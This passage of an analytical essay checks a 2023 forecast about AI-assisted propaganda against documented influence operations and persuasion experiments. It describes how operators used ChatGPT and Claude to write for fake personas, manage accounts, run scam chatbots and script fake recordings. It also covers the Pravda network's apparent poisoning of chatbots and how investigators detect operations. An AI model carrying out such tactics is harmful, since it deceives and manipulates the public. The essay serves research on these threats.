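It is also unclear whether the saved time leads to smaller teams. The reports described hundreds of staff. Musser had suggested that a bureaucracy that rewards departments for their size might avoid labour-saving technology, whereas a private contractor would have good reason to adopt it. Chinese officials did adopt the models, but apparently in addition to a large workforce. The prediction about efficiency is right about individual tasks, but nobody outside these organisations can tell how much the savings have changed their budgets.

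### New tactics

Goldstein and colleagues stressed one new tactic, the one-on-one chatbot. They had some reason to take it seriously, since an experiment had already found that talking to a chatbot could change people's intentions about getting a COVID-19 vaccine. But OpenAI did not report such a chatbot in any of the four influence operations it described in February 2026 or the two more it described in June.

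Criminals have built something close to it. The February report also describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, that used social media adverts to attract Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The adverts led to an AI chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and sent the men on to Telegram. There, a mix of automation and human scammers using ChatGPT kept up the conversation and pressed the men for larger and larger payments. The scammers' own messages suggest they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time.

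So the technology is good enough, and the difference is probably the reward. A scammer who spends days on one person may make thousands of dollars, while a propagandist changes at most one opinion and can't easily check whether it changed. Propagandists may also be running such chatbots on private models, which OpenAI can't see, so the lack of cases is weak evidence that they aren't.

Tailoring has been less specific than Goldstein and colleagues imagined. They thought a model might write a different article for every combination of readers' characteristics. CopyCop has adapted its articles to broad audiences in the United States, Britain and France, which a human editor could also do. GoLaxy promised more personal targeting. The clearest personal tailoring in the February report comes from a suspected Chinese attempt to recruit American officials and policy analysts as paid consultants.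 The users gave ChatGPT screenshots of one person's LinkedIn profile and asked for a flattering email that mentioned the person's background. OpenAI found no sign that anyone replied and did not class the case as an influence operation.

Data Center Bandwagon's operators used personal messages with less effort, because they needed to persuade only one person who already had an audience, not thousands of people. They posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers, clerks and investors, and had ChatGPT write messages urging a former Chinese police officer who lived there to speak about America's "dark side". OpenAI said this appeared to be a novel tactic. Propagandists have long cultivated influencers, but a model makes it easy to invent a varied group of admirers.

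In 2025, Anthropic reported that an influence-for-hire service had used Anthropic's model Claude to write for fake personas and to decide when they should comment on, like or share other people's posts. Bots had been liking and sharing posts automatically for years, but usually by following simple rules. Claude assessed each post, which a paid operator would otherwise have had to do. This is probably the strongest example supporting the prediction about new tactics. It also matters for the cost argument, because managing accounts is part of the distribution work that the formula leaves out.

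Propagandists can also try to influence someone else's chatbot. Goldstein and colleagues mentioned Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that became notorious for racist posts in 2016, and noted that researchers were studying subtler ways to "poison" language models. The main suspected case since then is the Pravda network, a Moscow-based group of websites that publishes large numbers of pro-Kremlin claims. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) tested ten leading AI tools for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, and reported in *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* that the tools repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time.

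Researchers disagree about how much the network contributes to such errors. The 33% applies to questions about false claims that the network had spread, so it is weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would encounter one. If the articles had got into a model's training data, the model might repeat their claims in many contexts. The damage would be narrower if a chatbot had searched the web for an obscure rumour and found it only on the Pravda sites, and a reliable article on the subject might be enough to fix it. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to ask the same questions with the network's pages blocked from search. In either case, the operators could have filled their websites by copying and pasting, as DC Weekly once did, because this tactic targets language models and doesn't require one to write the articles.

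## Whether the propaganda persuades, escapes detection and spreads

The forecast's two predictions about content were that propaganda would become more persuasive and harder to discover. The best-known test of the prediction about persuasion uses data from before the forecast.

### Persuasion in experiments

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, compared GPT-3's writing with real propaganda in a December 2021 survey of 8,221 American adults. They started with six short articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert Russian or Iranian campaigns. They had GPT-3 write three versions of each article, giving it a sentence or two containing the original's main point and three propaganda articles on other subjects as models of style. They also summed up each original in one claim, for example that Saudi Arabia had committed to help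 fund the wall on the US–Mexico border.

Participants rated the claims on four topics without reading anything about them. They then read one article on each of the other two topics and rated the claims on those topics.

| What participants read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% |
| GPT-3, all 18 articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3, leaving out two articles that missed the point | 45.6% |
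| GPT-3, after a fluent English speaker improved the prompts | 46.4% |
| Real propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3 with improved prompts, best of three on each topic | 52.7% |

The last figure is less impressive than it looks because the "best" articles were chosen by their survey results. A propagandist couldn't know those results without running a survey first, and choosing winners afterwards favours articles that were merely lucky. Otherwise GPT-3 roughly matched the real propaganda, which readers did not rate highly. Only 52.4% thought it well written, and 38.7% found it trustworthy.

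Goldstein and colleagues cited an early version of this result in their 2023 report. It was one of their reasons for the prediction, so it can't be an independent test of that prediction.

The survey about DC Weekly, the fake American news site, comes closer to a test because it used articles from a real operation. Wack and colleagues compared only articles about Russia's invasion of Ukraine, so that a change of subject would not distort the result. The AI-assisted articles roughly matched the older ones, but the older ones were copied from professional outlets, which made them harder to match than articles by a propagandist writing in a second language.

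People are also poor at spotting short AI-written posts. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes an experiment by Spitale and colleagues in which 697 people could not tell GPT-3's tweets from real users' tweets. They were slightly better at recognising false tweets as false when a person had written them (scoring 0.92, against 0.89 for GPT-3's). The difference is statistically significant but too small to matter much in practice.

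*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, in which 19 language models discussed 707 political issues with almost 77,000 participants in Britain. Training and prompting the models to persuade made them considerably more persuasive but also less accurate. Tailoring the arguments to the individual increased persuasion much less, which counts against the 2023 report's emphasis on personalised propaganda.

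Participants in all these experiments had agreed to read the text or hold the conversation, whereas most people scroll past a stranger's post. They also usually answered straight afterwards, before anyone could contradict what they had read. By the GPT-3 survey's figures, an article written by a propagandist would persuade about 230 of 1,000 attentive readers and one written by GPT-3 about 191, but with only ten readers either would persuade about two.

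There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. Goldstein and colleagues cited a study of American Twitter users in late 2017, which found that interacting with the Internet Research Agency's accounts did not substantially affect their political attitudes. They also cited a review that found strong evidence that long mass-media campaigns can change beliefs and behaviour, including voting. Whether a claim persuades people may therefore depend more on where it appears than on how well it is written.

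### The quality of published propaganda

*Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a review for the research company Graphika, compared the 2023 report's predictions with nine documented campaigns. It concluded that expectations of more sophisticated and convincing operations were "largely overstated". AI had increased the speed and volume of production, but the results often had poor grammar, broken text, stiff synthetic presenters or profile pictures that still carried an AI tool's watermark. One Chinese network, which Graphika named Falsos Amigos, republished material from the state broadcaster CGTN through 11 websites. Its summaries were flowery and full of emojis, and some of its thumbnail images still showed CGTN's logo.

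This is a fair verdict on the alarm of 2023 and 2024, but it is a little unfair to the 2023 report, which hedged its prediction and compared models only with weak writers. The report was also about text, while several of the flaws Graphika lists are in pictures and video. And the review could cover only campaigns that had been detected, which are probably cruder than the rest. Still, the forecasters did expect better content, and most of these campaigns show little sign of it.

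The bad grammar is strange, because by 2025 any leading chatbot could write correct English. Some of it probably comes from text that no chatbot wrote or checked. The operators of a Russian campaign promoting a supposed think tank, the International Burke Institute, told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clues that they were Russian. But according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), an article on the institute's website referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for "traffic light", the coalition's usual nickname, so the phrase was most likely a literal machine translation. One of the Telegram channels connected to the operation also promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy".

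The best evidence of an improvement comes from Bogus Bylines, an Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed in October 2026. Its operators used ChatGPT to polish long English articles, which they placed in real publications under invented names. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the tool had helped them write authentically enough for legitimate outlets, and that a similar Iranian operation would have struggled much more a few years earlier. This is almost exactly what the 2023 report forecast. Linvill's assessment is one expert's judgement, though, and nobody has compared the articles with what the same people could write unaided.

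### Detection

The prediction about discovery relied on copypasta (text copied and pasted across many posts) being a sign of propaganda. Political operatives often used bots to spread it between 2014 and 2016. Goldstein and colleagues noted that Twitter responded by reducing bots' influence on its list of trending topics, and that some well-funded state propagandists had since moved to more carefully developed personas. Copypasta was therefore already becoming a less useful signal before language models could vary the wording. Goldstein and colleagues also expected bot-detection systems to switch to other signals.

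Meta's experience fits that expectation. The company said in 2024 that propagandists' use of AI had not impeded its takedowns, because its investigators look mainly at how accounts behave rather than what they post. Using AI to reword a comment for each of 200 accounts does not hide that the accounts came from the same supplier.

Operators also still repeat themselves. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found that the Chinese network Spamouflage still floods platforms with identical videos, images and posts, and that several CopyCop sites ran nearly identical headlines. CopyCop's operators also left instructions to the model in articles and even in headlines. In the source code of a page on one Falsos Amigos site, an image address included a request for a "vibrant and sleek logo design for a news website". Investigators can search for this leftover text, much as they can for copypasta.

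AI companies can read what operators ask for, which gives them evidence that didn't exist before 2023. OpenAI's investigation of the Burke Institute began with some AI-generated social media posts and led to the website, its copied research and a group of Telegram channels. In the February 2026 case, one user's status reports revealed a much wider effort by Chinese law enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The operators of Dark Clark, a Russian operation that OpenAI exposed alongside Bogus Bylines, also used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, which Linvill called a shortcut that "helped get them caught".

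After Anthropic described an operation that had used its model, OpenAI recognised the people behind it as those responsible for A2Z, an operation OpenAI had disrupted the year before. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists influence operations among the abuses of Claude that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Publicity can also change what operators do. A Russian operation called Stop News used AI-generated images heavily until Meta and OpenAI reported on it. VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign digital interference, then found that the operation's use of such images had "fallen drastically".

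Detection can still be slow. The Burke Institute's website was registered in February 2025, 18 months before OpenAI exposed the operation. Bogus Bylines' first known article appeared in July 2025, about 15 months before OpenAI's report. Operators can also avoid the new signal by running a model privately, as CopyCop apparently does. The 2023 report was right that models would let propagandists vary their wording, but nobody has published figures that show whether a typical operation now survives longer than it did in 2020.

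### How far operations have spread

When OpenAI published its first cases in May 2024, Nimmo told NPR that AI could increase the volume of content and improve translation but did not solve the main problem, which was distribution. OpenAI's ratings on the Breakout Scale mostly support this, with some recent exceptions.

OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) shows how uncertain a rating can be. Stop News targeted Africa and Britain and was apparently run by a marketing company. In 2024 OpenAI put it in Category 3, largely because British websites seemed to have formed "information partnerships" with it. VIGINUM and other researchers later found that the operators had probably exploited technical flaws to add material to those sites without their administrators' knowledge, so OpenAI lowered the rating to Category 2.

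By then the operators were using ChatGPT to turn Russian texts into video scripts, translate the scripts into French and write prompts for another company's video generator. Their videos got between 87 and 63,300 views each. The main X account had 172 followers, and none of its posts had more than four retweets.

The table lists some of the ratings. The rating for Data Center Bandwagon comes from SlashGear's *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers*, and the separate ratings for Bogus Bylines come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

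| OpenAI's report | Operation | Category | Evidence of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Five operations, including STOIC's | None above 2 | Little engagement from real users |
| October 2024 | Stop News | 3, lowered to 2 in October 2025 | Apparent partnerships, probably fictional |
| June 2026 | Data Center Bandwagon | 1 | No meaningful spread beyond its own accounts |
| August 2026 | Burke Institute | Low 3 | Telegram channels, mostly with 10,000 to 20,000 followers |
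| October 2026 | Bogus Bylines | 4 for articles, 2 for comments | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets |
| October 2026 | Dark Clark | 5 | Press coverage and a response from a member of the European Parliament |

The highest ratings are all recent, but two or three cases are weak evidence of a trend. OpenAI had exposed 30 influence operations by October 2026. Few of the campaigns OpenAI tracks rate above 1 or 2, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026).

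Bot Mutiny also reports OpenAI's conclusion that operations that get material into real media tend to reach further than those relying on fake accounts. This is plausible, but on the Breakout Scale it is partly true by definition, because an operation enters Category 4 when mainstream media amplify it.

Meta similarly concluded, in a statement quoted by Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, that the feared risks from AI had not materialised in a significant way in the many elections of 2024, and that any impact had been "modest and limited in scope". Anthropic reported that election-related activity made up less than 0.5% of its models' use that year, rising to just over 1% shortly before the American vote. This figure is weak evidence either way, since an influence operation could produce a lot of propaganda with a tiny share of a popular chatbot's output. Meta could see the effects better, though only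 on its own platforms, and it had an obvious interest in finding that they were small.

Researchers also disagree about individual cases. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy describe engagement with CopyCop's posts as minimal, but they also report VIGINUM's finding that the operation achieved very high visibility. Both could be right if a few of its stories spread widely while thousands went unread. View counts can also overstate an operation's success. Shadow Play, a pro-China network of at least 30 YouTube channels with AI-generated voices, accumulated 120 million views, but Sadek and Fulde-Hardy judged that it failed to attract organic engagement.

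### What the models contributed

Goldstein and colleagues expected that language models could write long articles in seconds, sparing propagandists the risks of plagiarizing or of hiring writers who didn't know whom they were working for. Russian military intelligence had run a fake news site, the Inside Syria Media Center, whose invented journalists copied one another's work until an editor at another publication noticed. People linked to the Internet Research Agency had hired unwitting freelance journalists, some of whom looked into their employer and helped to expose it.

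The operators of the Burke Institute had access to ChatGPT but still plagiarised articles. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the institute's supposed experts and found that 34 were copies. The Burke Institute credited one of them, a Migration Policy Institute article on migration, to an Australian professor of food science. The operators probably wanted the authority of real scholarship, which a model can only imitate. The rest of the site, none of which was written by OpenAI's models, ran hostile reports on Western countries and promoted a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia.

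The operation mainly used ChatGPT to write posts advertising the institute, and these typically got few views. ChatGPT may have helped more with the Telegram channels, which had the operation's largest audiences. One operator used it to write posts for a German channel called Lahme Ente ("lame duck"), and another used it to make logos for a dozen channels. It is unclear how the channels gained their followers, though the logos are unlikely to have been the reason.

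Dark Clark relied on hired writers, whom the forecasters thought language models would make unnecessary. Its operators controlled the Social Research Center, which claimed to be a platform for research on Latin America's relations with India and its Indian diaspora. They used the name Mia Clark to hire researchers in Latin America, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Lautman (2026) reports in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that the centre produced more than 60 articles, many of them original research. The researchers were valuable to the operators for much more than their text, because employees can also interview experts and make an organisation look real.

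Dark Clark received its high rating for an incident that had little to do with the centre. By their own account, the operators emailed schools in Lima in May 2026 from an address that appeared to belong to the regional education authority, and told them to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. NPR found a Peruvian news report of one such event. A Polish outlet then picked up the story, and a far-right member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country.

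The trick needed a convincing email, a school that obeyed it and a subject that was bound to anger people in Poland. A model could have helped with the email, but there is no public evidence that one did. Even the operators' role is slightly uncertain, because their reports also claimed credit for events they had not caused.

ChatGPT probably contributed more to Dark Clark's other fakes. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the operators used it to create supposedly leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online. During protests in Bolivia, for example, they released a fake recording of a state water company employee saying that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied it. If ChatGPT wrote that script, it helped produce a rumour that officials felt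 they had to answer. But fakes were a minority of what the operators used ChatGPT for, and most of the rest was internal reporting.

Bogus Bylines offers the strongest evidence that language models help propagandists. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to refine articles under their names about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and to draft emails offering the articles to editors. One of the outlets that published them had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, according to Antoniuk, and the Middle East Monitor alone published at least 21 of the articles.

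Even so, Category 4 sounds more impressive than what happened. The outlets were small or medium-sized, and many of the articles drew few comments or reactions. At least one of the fake journalists posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site, where anyone can sign up and staff don't review posts before publication. Propagandists had also got past editors without AI. For example, sympathetic publications ran the Inside Syria Media Center's articles as outside contributions.

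The same Iranian operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of comments in English and Persian, which they posted on social media. Hardly anyone liked or replied to the comments. The articles came from the same operators and model, but editors were willing to publish them.
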